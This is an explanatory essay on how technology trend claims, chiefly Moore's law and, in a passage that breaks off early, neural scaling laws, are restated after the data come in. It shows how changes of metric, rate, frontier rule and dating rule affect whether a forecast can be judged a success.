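# Redefining technology trends after the fact, and what it does to the credibility of forecasts

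## What a trend claim has to specify

A technology trend is a regularity in how fast some measured quantity changes, such as the number of components on a chip, the price of a solar panel, or the computing power used to train an AI model. Moore's law is the most familiar example. Engineers plan products around such trends, and forecasters extend them to estimate what machines will be able to do in ten or twenty years. A trend claim is a statement that a named quantity has changed, and will keep changing, at a stated rate.

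People often restate trend claims as data come in, using a new metric, a different rate or another choice of which products count. Some restatements correct mistakes, but others make a failed forecast look successful, sometimes without anyone intending it. A report that a trend "held" for decades therefore doesn't establish whether the original forecast was right or was revised to fit the data. To find out, readers need a record of the original claim that is detailed enough to reveal later changes.

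### Doubling times

Most technology trend claims describe exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual way to give the rate is the doubling time, d. If the quantity starts at N0, then after a time t it stands at

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/d)

with t and d in the same unit. After one doubling time the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; after three it is 3 and the quantity is eight times its starting value. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

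log2 N(t) = log2 N0 + t/d

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. This is why charts of technical progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios and the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 500 to 1,000. Exponential growth appears there as a straight line, and a slowdown as a bend. The same axis makes errors look small. If it runs from one to a million, a point that misses the line by a factor of two is off by only 5% of the chart's height.

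Many sources give growth per year instead of a doubling time. A quantity that grows g-fold a year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, so one that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024 times | 10 years |
| 18 months | 59% | about 102 times | 15 years |
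| 24 months | 41% | 32 times | 20 years |
| 36 months | 26% | about 10 times | 30 years |

A seemingly small change in doubling time, from 18 months to 24, cuts the growth predicted over ten years by more than two thirds. A forecaster who can choose either figure after the decade is over can therefore claim success for two outcomes that differ by about a factor of three.

### The parts of a claim

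A trend claim has to specify eight things before anyone can check it: the rate, the metric, the frontier rule, the dating rule, the form of the curve, the period covered, the data vintage and the deviation that would count as failure. Changing any of them changes the claim, even if the headline stays the same.

The metric is the quantity counted, with its unit and measuring procedure. "AI computing power is growing exponentially" could refer to several metrics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to its *Data Insights*. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training a frontier model, with the price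 of the hardware spread over its useful life, grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, or 2.9-fold without the models trained on Google's TPU chips, whose costs are harder to establish. The first quantity doubles in about five months, and the other two in about nine.

The measuring procedure can affect a forecast of when a trend will reach a given level while hardly affecting a forecast of its growth rate. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, publishes the models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. This requires an estimate of how long people take on each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied those estimates and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift every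 horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A forecast of the growth rate would therefore still hold, but a forecast of the date by which models will manage month-long tasks would be off by 1.2 doubling times.

The frontier rule determines which products or models count as data points. Researchers who study technical change often count only those that set a record. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) bases the long-run trend on the points that beat everything before them in a whole field. It leaves out the curves of single companies and product generations, which can flatten while the field keeps improving.

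The rule for choosing which models to count can change the measured trend considerably, even when the data stay the same. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) counted a model as large-scale if its training compute (the computing power used to train it) was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of its time, on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* replaced this with a simpler rule that counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. Applied to the same data for 2010 to May 2024, the old rule gives growth by a factor of 3.7 a year and the new one by a factor of 5.3. Over ten years, the totals those rates produce differ by a factor of about 36.

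Under the new rule, the exact cut-off hardly matters, since any choice from the top five to the top twenty gives growth of between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold. That consistency doesn't help in choosing between the rules. Including or excluding individual systems can also change the estimate. Epoch AI puts frontier growth since 2018 at 3.3-fold a year with two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in the sample, and at 4.2-fold without them.

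A trend claim also has to specify whose frontier it describes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested an explanation for the two speeds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). In this explanation, the industry's frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models did, while Anthropic's own frontier sped up only in late 2025. If so, the claims that progress doubled its speed in 2024 and that it did so in late 2025 could both be true, the first of the industry's frontier and the second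 of Anthropic's.

A trend claim also has to specify whether each data point is dated by announcement, release or volume production. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, the robotaxi company, will "expand to London", which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, months apart. A constant delay between announcement and sale doesn't affect the growth rate, because it shifts every date by the same amount, but a lengthening delay makes growth slower when measured by date of sale. Suppose a product's capacity doubles every 24 months by announcement date, and over ten years the delay between announcement and sale grows from zero to one year. By date of sale, the same five doublings take eleven years, so the doubling time is 26.4 months.

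A trend claim also has to specify the form of the curve. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight forms to each of four measures of AI capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and tested how well each predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one of them for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar case about the time horizon. Curves that nearly coincide over the observed years can diverge widely in the years being forecast. Epoch's finding of acceleration held under four ways of selecting the data points, so changing the frontier rule does not always change the answer.

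The choice of period can affect the measured growth rate as much as the frontier rule does. In Epoch's training-compute data, the compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, when the Transformer, the design they are based on, was introduced. For the top ten language models, it grew about fivefold a year from mid-2020, after they had caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds. Both starting points have a rationale, but Epoch found the second by looking for a bend in the data.

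A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. Scores and estimates change after publication, even when the product being measured does not. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In a later version from Epoch AI, the same model scores 153.06. The date of the speed-up also moved, from April 2024 to September 2024, but the later analysis had also changed the form of the curve by fitting separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. An old forecast is hard to judge fairly if the data its author saw is no longer available. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still offers the raw data behind the first version of its results.

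A trend claim has to specify how large a deviation would count as failure, which is the part forecasters most easily leave out. Epoch checked its growth rates by projecting from GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020, to March 2023. Fourfold growth a year gave 1 × 10^25 operations for the largest model, and fivefold gave 3 × 10^25. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25, which Epoch took as support. But using only data from before GPT-3, the plausible rates ran from threefold to sevenfold a year, which put the low and high projections for March 2023 about tenfold apart. Epoch judged that range "reasonably consistent" with the outcome too. Without a tolerance fixed beforehand, it is hard to say what result would have been inconsistent.

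A sensible tolerance also has to widen with time. The 2020 paper on improvement rates reports that large collections of technology data look most like a random walk around an exponential. In a random walk, each year's surprise permanently shifts the level, so the typical gap between forecast and outcome grows with the square root of the time elapsed. The wording of a claim matters as much as the width of its tolerance. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bet went to an arbiter.

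### Four kinds of change

Suppose a company sells a series of memory cards called Marlo. In January 2020 the largest holds 64 gigabytes, and an analyst publishes the claim that the capacity of the largest Marlo card on sale will double every 24 months until 2030. At that rate, the largest card would hold 512 gigabytes in January 2026. According to the analyst's records, the largest card on sale that month holds 256 gigabytes, half the forecast.

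The analyst might notice that the company has announced a 512-gigabyte card, start counting cards from the date they are announced, and report that the trend held. This would be a redefinition, meaning a change to part of the claim after some of the relevant data are in. A redefinition can be open and made for good reasons. When Epoch changed its frontier rule, it explained that the new rule was less sensitive to outliers and closer to what people mean by "frontier", and it also gave the growth rate under the old rule so that readers could undo the change. Defra, the British environment department, likewise asks its statisticians to compare original and revised estimates directly. The forecasting platform Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* go further and discourage any change once a question is open, because people have already submitted forecasts based on the old wording.

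Or the analyst might find that a clerk typed 256 for a card that holds 512. Fixing the entry is a correction, meaning the repair of an error in measuring or calculating, and the forecast did come true. The *Corrections and revisions policy for official statistics* requires the English official statisticians who work under it to publish a prominent notice stating the cause of such an error and the extent of its effect. They treat the planned addition of late data separately, as a scheduled revision whose date they announce in advance.

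In practice, a correction can be hard to tell from a redefinition from the outside. In March 2026 METR corrected its curve fitting by removing a mistaken term, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also lists alternative fits, just as reasonable as the one in use, that would lower them by up to 35%. Switching to one of those fits would be a redefinition, because it wouldn't fix a mistake.

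An open revision keeps the old forecast on record. In this example, the analyst writes that capacity reached only half of what she forecast in 2020, that it has doubled every 36 months, and that she now expects that rate to continue. Her old forecast for January 2030 was 2,048 gigabytes, and her new one is about 645. The old forecast still counts as a miss, and only cards sold after January 2026 can be used to test the new one.

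In the last case, the analyst gives a new claim an old name. People now call the original claim "Marlo's law". She publishes a chart showing that the cards' data transfer speed has doubled every 24 months, and titles it "Marlo's law". She isn't trying to rescue the capacity forecast, and the new claim may well be right. But a reader who knows that Marlo's law dates from 2020 will credit the new claim with six years of successful prediction, even though the analyst chose transfer speed after seeing how those six years went. People have also used "Moore's law" for more than one quantity.

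## Moore's law: several quantities under one name

Moore's law started as a forecast about manufacturing costs. In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of silicon carrying many electronic components, such as transistors (tiny switches), resistors and capacitors. Chips then cost more than the same circuits assembled from separate parts, and Moore wanted to convince readers that they would soon cost less. Since then, people have used "Moore's law" for claims about the number of components on a chip, their density, the speed of processors and the price of computing power. These quantities grew at different rates, so whether the law held depends on which one the speaker means.

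### The forecast of 1965

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) estimates the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest at a given time. Adding components at first makes each one cheaper, because the same silicon and package hold more of them. But it also lowers the yield, the share of finished chips that work, and past a certain number the losses outweigh the savings. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, and expected it to be about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

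Moore claimed that this number, the "complexity for minimum component costs", had roughly doubled every year and would probably keep doing so for at least ten years. He gave no tolerance, and his round figures don't quite fit that rate. Microprocessor Report (2004) pointed out that yearly doubling from 50 gives 1,600 components in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975.

The evidence for the yearly rate came from a different series. One chart in the article showed cost curves, with the cheapest point at about ten components in 1962. Growth from ten to 50 in three years is a doubling about every 15.5 months, and at that rate the cheapest chip of 1975 would have had only about 11,000 components. The other chart showed actual devices, from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip with about 60 components in 1965. Their component counts had doubled every year, and Moore extended this line to 1975. He recalled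 in *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) that the 1965 chip was still in Fairchild's laboratory, so the dating rule already mixed products on sale with one that wasn't.

Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, explained how he had connected the two charts. Costs rise steeply beyond the cheapest point, so he reasoned that the most complex chip on the market could not be much more complex than the one with the lowest cost per component. A chart of the most complex chips would then also show roughly where the cheapest point was. Two rough cost estimates are too few to establish a rate, but the difference between 11,000 and 65,000 shows how much the forecast depended on that reasoning.

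### The review of 1975

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and he went back to his forecast in a conference talk. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year, and tried to work out where the growth had come from. The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the first transistor of 1959. Finer lines had made components about 32 times denser. Together these gave 20 × 32 = 640. But sixteen yearly doublings give about 65,000, which left a factor of about 100 to explain. Moore attributed it to what he later called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface:

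20 × 32 × 100 = 64,000

Moore had measured the first two factors but not the third, cleverness. To estimate it, he took the total from what he called "the annual doubling law" and divided by the other two factors. A total of 32,000 gives a factor of 50 for cleverness, and a total of 16,384 gives about 26. The calculation can't be evidence that the forecast came true, because it assumes that it did.

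The most complex chip in the talk was a 16,384-bit memory built as a charge-coupled device, or CCD, a structure that packs its elements side by side with almost no space between them. Moore's chart shows it at roughly 32,000 components, and in 1995 he confirmed that he had counted two components per bit. By 2006 he remembered it as a 32-kilobit device. Whether counted in bits or in components, the chip falls short of the 64,000 components in his calculation.

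Moore then used the breakdown to forecast a slowdown. A CCD has hardly any wasted space, so he thought clever design could add at most another factor of four. Future growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. He made this revision openly, before the data came in, and gave his reason. He was probably not trying to protect a reputation for prediction, since the new rate was less impressive and meant that his own trend was about to break.

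Moore got the new two-year doubling rate about right but its starting date wrong. In 1975 Intel had CCD memories of 64 and 256 kilobits in development, and he expected them to sustain yearly doubling for about five more years. Intel's engineers then discovered that alpha radiation from the packaging could erase bits in memory chips, and that CCDs were especially vulnerable. The larger CCDs never reached the market, and growth slowed at once, in 1975. Over five years, yearly doubling multiplies a quantity by 32, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 5.7, so the forecast was nearly six times too high from 1980 onwards. The common story that Moore correctly predicted two-year doubling in 1975 leaves out the timing error.

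In 1995 Moore showed his 1975 forecast beside the actual chips, admitted the error, and added a second line for what he "should have said". This line starts at 32,000 components, slows immediately, and grows at the combined rate of larger chips and finer features. On his 1975 figures that rate is a doubling every 20.6 months, because the two factors account for 9.3 of the 16 doublings. He had rounded their share down to half, which gave him a doubling every two years. The redrawn line matches the twenty years after 1975 much better than the original. It is also an accommodation, since he drew it after seeing the data for those years, and his label made this clear.

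### From the cheapest chip to the most complex

Moore announced the change of rate but not the change of metric that came with it. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the 1965 forecast concerned the chip with the lowest cost per component, while the 1975 review plotted the most complex chips available. Tuomi also objects to the use of the 16,384-bit CCD as an example. Intel sold it for only a few months before withdrawing it, so it was probably not the cheapest way to buy a component in 1975.

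Moore's argument about steep cost curves is a partial answer. If no firm can afford to sell chips far beyond the point of lowest cost per component, the two metrics should stay close together. But the argument applies best to products that sell in volume over several years, so a memory chip that Intel soon dropped is a poor test of it.

The choice of data point makes a large difference to the result. Starting from 64 components in 1965, the possible values for 1975 imply these doubling times:

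| Value used for 1975 | Number | Share of the forecast | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast itself | 65,536 | 100% | 12 months |
| The CCD, at two components per bit | 32,000 | 49% | about 13 months |
| The CCD, at one component per bit | 16,384 | 25% | 15 months |
| Intel's 8080 processor, transistors only | 4,500 | 7% | about 20 months |

The second row uses Moore's own count, which shows that he missed by one doubling out of ten. That is a very good result for a forecast of thousandfold growth based on a handful of early devices, even without the extra factor of two from the 1975 calculation. The last row is not a fair test of the most complex chip, because memory chips had far more components than processors did. It matters because later charts of Moore's law usually show processors, and a curve that uses a memory chip for 1975 and processors afterwards joins two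 series at very different levels.

The rule for dating a chip matters just as much. Tuomi's example is the 16-kilobit DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, the standard type of computer memory). It was available in 1976, but he would date it to about 1983 if shipments are a guide to when it was cheapest to make. Counting a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, it had about 32,768 components, nine doublings from 64 in 1965. That implies a doubling time of just under 15 months if the chip is dated to 1976, or 24 months if it is dated to 1983. The later date fits Moore's 1965 metric more closely, so applying that metric strictly might have given the two-year rate from the beginning.

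Moore (1979), in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?*, made the new frontier rule explicit. He described the curve as an envelope around the most complex circuits on the market and noted that most circuits fell well below it. Many of Intel's own products from 1977 and 1978 missed the limit by large factors. His chart had no points between 1965 and 1968 because, he explained, it was hard to identify any product from those years that came close to the limit. The industry could make chips more complex than any it could find uses for. This shortfall would have appeared as a run of points below the line on a chart of the most complex chip sold each year, but on Moore's chart those years are blank and the line continues through them.

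That explanation appeared in the 1979 talk, but the chart had already reached a wider public without it. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the 1975 version in *Science* under a title that referred only to circuit complexity. Moore's title had specified "complex integrated circuits", which at least hinted that he had selected the points.

The 1965 metric covered only manufacturing cost, and in 1979 Moore reported that design was becoming the larger expense. Even someone who wanted to keep the metric would have had to decide whether to include design costs. Including them would have measured the full cost of a component better, but it would also have redefined the metric.

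### Where the 18 months came from

The best-known version of Moore's law gives a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore never proposed for the number of components. He repeatedly protested, "I never said 18 months," including to Gibbs (1997) in *Gordon E. Moore*. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him attributing the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who reasoned that computer performance would double every 18 months because the number of transistors was doubling every two years and the transistors themselves were getting faster.

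If performance is the number of transistors multiplied by their speed, the growth rates of the two, in doublings per month, add up. A doubling time of 24 months for the number and 72 months for the speed gives 1/24 + 1/72 = 1/18, or one doubling every 18 months. Tuomi doubts that the 18-month figure could have come from such a sum, because people already used it in the 1980s, when clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes per second) were rising slowly. But his own data make the sum look plausible. He reports that desktop clock speeds grew about fourfold in the first decade of his series, or one doubling every 60 months. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, performance then doubles about every 17 months.

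The assumption about performance is the weak point, because doubling the transistors doesn't double the work a processor does, and some of the added transistors are used only for memory. Tuomi found that Intel processors' instructions per second grew about tenfold in their first ten years, a doubling time of about 36 months, or twice House's figure. Instructions per second is also a poor measure of performance, since one instruction can do much more work than another.

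Memory chips are another possible source of the 18-month figure. DRAM makers typically quadrupled capacity with each generation, and a fourfold increase every three years is a doubling every 18 months. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* gives a doubling time of about 18 months for memory chips and about two years for processors. So the figure was roughly right for memory chips, and people then applied it to other products.

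By the turn of the century, accounts of the 1965 article had also replaced its original rate with 18 months. Tuomi quotes Intel's website in April 2002 as saying that Moore's original paper had predicted a doubling every 18 months and that the law still held. Intel later removed the doubling times from the page, which made the statement more accurate but impossible to refute. The industry's official roadmap for 2001 defined the law as a doubling every 18 months, yet its near-term forecasts for processors assumed a doubling every three years.

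*More on Moore's Law* (Brenner, 2001) points out that a *Physics Today* chart of Intel processors from the early 1970s to the late 1990s showed a doubling time of about 26 months, while its caption described the growth as "a factor of four every three years", or a doubling every 18 months. Over 25 years, the results of those two rates differ by a factor of about 35. The chart directly above the caption contradicted it, yet editors and referees evidently let the error pass. The mistake is an ordinary one, but it shows that a familiar law's reputation for accuracy may depend little on anyone checking it.

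### Density, speed and price

Other writers changed the quantity as well as the rate. Tuomi traces one popular version, that the number of transistors per square inch doubles every 18 months, to a 1992 book by Robert Cringely. This sounds like a paraphrase of Moore but is a much stronger claim, because Moore counted transistors per chip, and part of the growth he counted came from larger chips. Chip area doubled about every 44 months from 1959 to 1975. If that had continued, doubling the density every 18 months would have doubled the number of transistors per chip about every 13 months, close to the rate Moore gave up in 1975.

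Politicians and business leaders preferred versions about computing power, since few people have reason to care about transistors. Tuomi distinguishes claims about a chip's processing power from claims about the power of a whole computer, which also depends on memory, disks and software. Neither kind of power has a stable metric. The organisations that publish standard speed tests revise them every few years, partly because the work people do on computers changes and partly because manufacturers learn to tune their products to the tests. They deliberately make new versions incompatible with old ones, so a curve covering several decades has to combine results from different tests.

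The price version states that the cost of a given amount of computing power halves every 18 months. Tuomi's criticism of this version goes too far because of an arithmetic error. He cites estimates that the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell by about 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year in the early 1990s and 41% a year in the late 1990s. He converts these to halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, but those are the times in which something growing at these rates would double. A price that falls by 41% a year is down to 59% of its starting level after one year and 35% after two, so it halves in about 16 months. The correct halving times for the two earlier periods are about 42 and 20 months.

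With this correction, the price version was wrong for the 1980s, close in the early 1990s and slightly too cautious for the late 1990s. Tuomi's more general complaint, that nobody knew how to measure the price properly, still holds. Statisticians have to decide how much of a new computer's price pays for its better features, and different methods give very different answers. Another estimate he cites, for 1995 to 2000, has prices falling by only 17% a year, or halving every 45 months. Both defenders and critics of the 18-month price law could have cited a respectable study of the same computers.

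### How regular was the growth?

The strongest evidence for a steady trend comes from Intel's processors. The first was the 4004, released in 1971 with 2,250 transistors by the count Tuomi uses. The Pentium 4, released in 2000, had 42 million. The number of transistors therefore grew almost 19,000-fold in 29 years, an average of one doubling every 24.5 months.

Tuomi also fitted separate curves to different periods, and these look much less regular. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, closer to every 33 months after Intel introduced the 80386 family in the 1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. He concludes that Moore's law "never was valid".

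In a 2003 reply to Tuomi, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose own forecasts rely on exponential trends, defended exponential growth as a description of computing. Tuomi's own data on transistor counts lend that position considerable support. Doubling every two years from the 4004 gives 52 million transistors in 2000, only 24% more than the Pentium 4 had. The fit is worse for 1997, when the same rate gives 18 million and the Pentium II had about 7.5 million. An error of a factor of 2.5 is large for a firm planning a factory, but small compared with growth of several thousandfold. Doubling every 18 months fits far worse, giving about 1.5 billion transistors for 2000.

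The two methods disagree partly because they use different frontier rules. Tuomi's fits include all the processors Intel sold up to the Pentium III, among them cheaper and low-power models not meant to set records. The end-point method compares only a first product with a leading one. Its result also reflects a late jump in transistor counts that has little effect on the fits. Around 1998 Intel began putting more cache, a fast memory previously kept on separate chips, on the same silicon as the processor. One version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and the next version, a couple of months later, had 19 million, with all the additional transistors in the cache. If the series stops at the Pentium II in 1997, the doubling time is almost 27 months instead of 24.5.

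Tuomi is right that the rate varied and that most published versions were wrong, but a two-year doubling time is a fair summary of the whole period. It is less impressive as a prediction. In 1975 Moore forecast that the most complex chips of any kind would double in complexity every year until about 1980. Nobody in 1971 published a claim that Intel's processors would double their transistors every two years until 2000. That claim combines the two-year rate from the later part of Moore's 1975 forecast with a product line and a starting date that people chose afterwards.

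Microprocessor Report calculated what each version of the law would give for 2004, starting from 50 components in 1965. Doubling every year gives 27.4 trillion transistors, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every two years 37 million. The magazine judged the last figure "just about right" for an economical processor, although the Pentium 4 of that year had 125 million transistors and Intel's largest processor had 592 million. A fairer calculation for the two-year rate starts from Moore's 32,000 components in 1975, because he never applied that rate to earlier years. It gives about 740 million for 2004, which is much too high for an ordinary processor but quite close to the largest one. Without an agreed rule for which processor to compare and how close the result must be, an author can describe either calculation as a success.

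### A forecast that became a target

Chip makers used the trend to decide what to build and when, so it continued partly because they planned around it. Moore told Gibbs that the law had become, in one respect, a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and put in the effort to do so.

Competition kept companies to this pace. A company that brought out a memory chip late found that its rivals had already increased production, lowered their costs and cut their prices. Trying to get too far ahead was also risky. In the race to produce the 64-kilobit DRAM, many American firms tried new techniques that would also prepare them for the next generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took most of the sales. Moore believed that the curve had helped them,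 because once everyone could see that memory capacity quadrupled with each generation, a newcomer knew what to aim for.

In his 2006 account, Moore recalled that companies hadn't explicitly analysed the pace at first, but then recognised a pattern and deliberately tried to continue it. Their joint roadmap later set a goal of a new manufacturing process every three years, each doubling the density of components. Because firms were aware of the trend and tried to beat one another to the target, they sped the trend up, moving to a new process every two years.

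Tuomi rejects the idea that Moore's law drove the chip industry. He attributes the industry's growth to unusual economic conditions, including inventions elsewhere, such as the calculator, the personal computer and the web, that created demand for whatever chip makers could produce. The uneven growth of Intel's processors fits his account better than the idea that engineers kept to a fixed rate of improvement. But the two explanations are compatible, because a shared schedule can coordinate suppliers, equipment makers and rivals while outside demand determines whether they can afford to keep to it.

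A target that people revise and then meet is weak evidence that its author foresaw the future. Suppose a forecaster with real insight into chip technology would name the right rate 80% of the time. If firms made their plans without reference to the forecast, someone without insight might name it 10% of the time. Success would then be eight times as likely with insight as without, and observers should raise their opinion of the forecaster considerably. Now suppose the whole industry adopts the forecast as its schedule, slowing it when it proves too hard and speeding it up when it proves too easy. Even an arbitrary rate within the feasible range might then come true 60% of the time. Success would be only about 1.3 times as likely with insight as without, so observers would learn very little from it.

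Decades of two-year doubling show that such a pace was physically possible and affordable, since no schedule can overcome the limits of physics or a lack of buyers. A forecaster can reasonably expect an industry to continue on a path that it has the money, plans and motive to follow. But the record doesn't justify treating Moore's law as a natural regularity that would have continued without the industry's coordination, or applying its reputation to a technology that has no such coordination.

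Moore's first forecast is stronger evidence of insight than the later decades, because in 1965 the industry had not yet organised itself around his curve. But others were making forecasts too. In 1964 Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut many chips. Moore, who was in the audience, thought this was ridiculous. He later acknowledged that the industry had achieved it, but Knowles's forecast never became a law. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, whom Moore considered the most perceptive of the speakers, turned out to be the furthest from the truth.

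### "Dead" and "alive and well"

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead. The same month Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, said it was "alive and well". The Chip Letter quotes both and suggests that imprecision about what the law means may explain the disagreement. Each man also had a commercial interest in his answer. Intel sells its ability to make ever smaller transistors. Nvidia designs chips that other companies make, and it gains if customers believe that progress now depends on design.

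Density and cost used to improve together, but they can now improve at different rates. In 2015 IEEE Spectrum reported that the area of a transistor had been shrinking by about 25% a year over the previous decade, while the cost of making each square centimetre of silicon had been rising by about 10% a year. At those rates, density doubled about every 29 months, but the cost of a transistor took about 43 months to halve. If the cost per square centimetre instead rose by a third each year, transistors would stop getting cheaper even if they kept shrinking at the same rate. Moore's law could then continue as a count of transistors even though it would be over by the 1965 metric.

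The names of manufacturing processes no longer show whether Moore's law has held. In the 1980s the industry named each generation after the capacity of its memory chips. In the early 1990s it switched to the size of the features on the chip, in millionths and later billionths of a metre. The names still look like lengths, but they no longer match the size of the features. According to figures quoted by The Chip Letter, a "5-nanometre" process has a spacing of 48 nanometres between transistor gates and 36 nanometres between the finest wires. If the names were real dimensions, going from 7 to 5 nanometres would nearly double the density, because (7/5)² is 1.96. Names that shrink by about 30% each time therefore suggest that density doubles at every step, whether or not it does. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's roadmap, proposed replacing the names with the two spacings and the number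 of layers of devices, which would give forecasters a metric they could check.

In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, Chris Mack, an expert on chip manufacturing, deals with the changes of meaning by numbering the versions. He uses "Moore's Law 1.0" for adding components to a chip and "2.0" for making them smaller and cheaper. This is more honest than using one name for everything. His "3.0", however, refers to combining different functions on one chip, such as a camera sensor and the circuits that process its images. He gives it no unit or rate, and says it offers no regular road map. It may well describe where the industry is going, but it isn't a trend claim, and no outcome could contradict it.

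In 1995 Moore joked that "Moore's law" had come to cover "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Taken literally, this definition means the law can never fail, because a quantity that stops growing exponentially no longer qualifies.

Some people now use the name "Huang's law", after Nvidia's chief executive, for the rapid growth in the performance of the company's AI chips. The new name makes it clear that this is a separate claim from Moore's, but the metric needs as much care. Performance here usually means arithmetic operations per second, which can rise through better manufacturing, instructions that do more work at once, shorter number formats, and "sparsity", which means skipping multiplications by zero. A chip that works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can do roughly twice as many operations with similar circuitry,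 but each operation is less precise. Designers can repeat that step only a few times, since four halvings reduce a 16-bit number to a single bit. Anyone extending Huang's law would need to separate the sources of growth and work out how much further each can go, as Moore did in 1975 when he lowered his forecast because one source was nearly exhausted.

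## Neural scaling laws: new exponents and new variables

AI developers use faster chips to train larger models on more data, and neural scaling laws predict how much this will reduce a model's error. Unlike Moore's law, a scaling law contains no dates. It relates error to model size, training data and training compute, so predicting a date also requires a forecast of how quickly compute will grow. Since 2020 researchers have changed the numbers in the best-known law, including the one developers use to decide how large a model to build. They have also applied the word "scaling" to other inputs and other measures of success, which makes it harder to say whether the original law has held.

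### What the formula predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. Test loss is the loss on text that researchers kept out of the training data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed what has become the most popular formula:

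L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the model-size penalty by about 21%.

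*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-estimated the constants. The new values can be used to compare two models that DeepMind trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives penalties of 0.050 for size and 0.132 for data. Adding these to an E of 1.817 gives a loss of about 2.00. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives penalties of 0.081 and 0.075 and a loss of about 1.97.

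Despite that seemingly trivial difference, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. The formula predicts which model will have the lower loss, but not what either will score on exams or whether anyone will find the better model more useful.

### From 0.73 to 0.5

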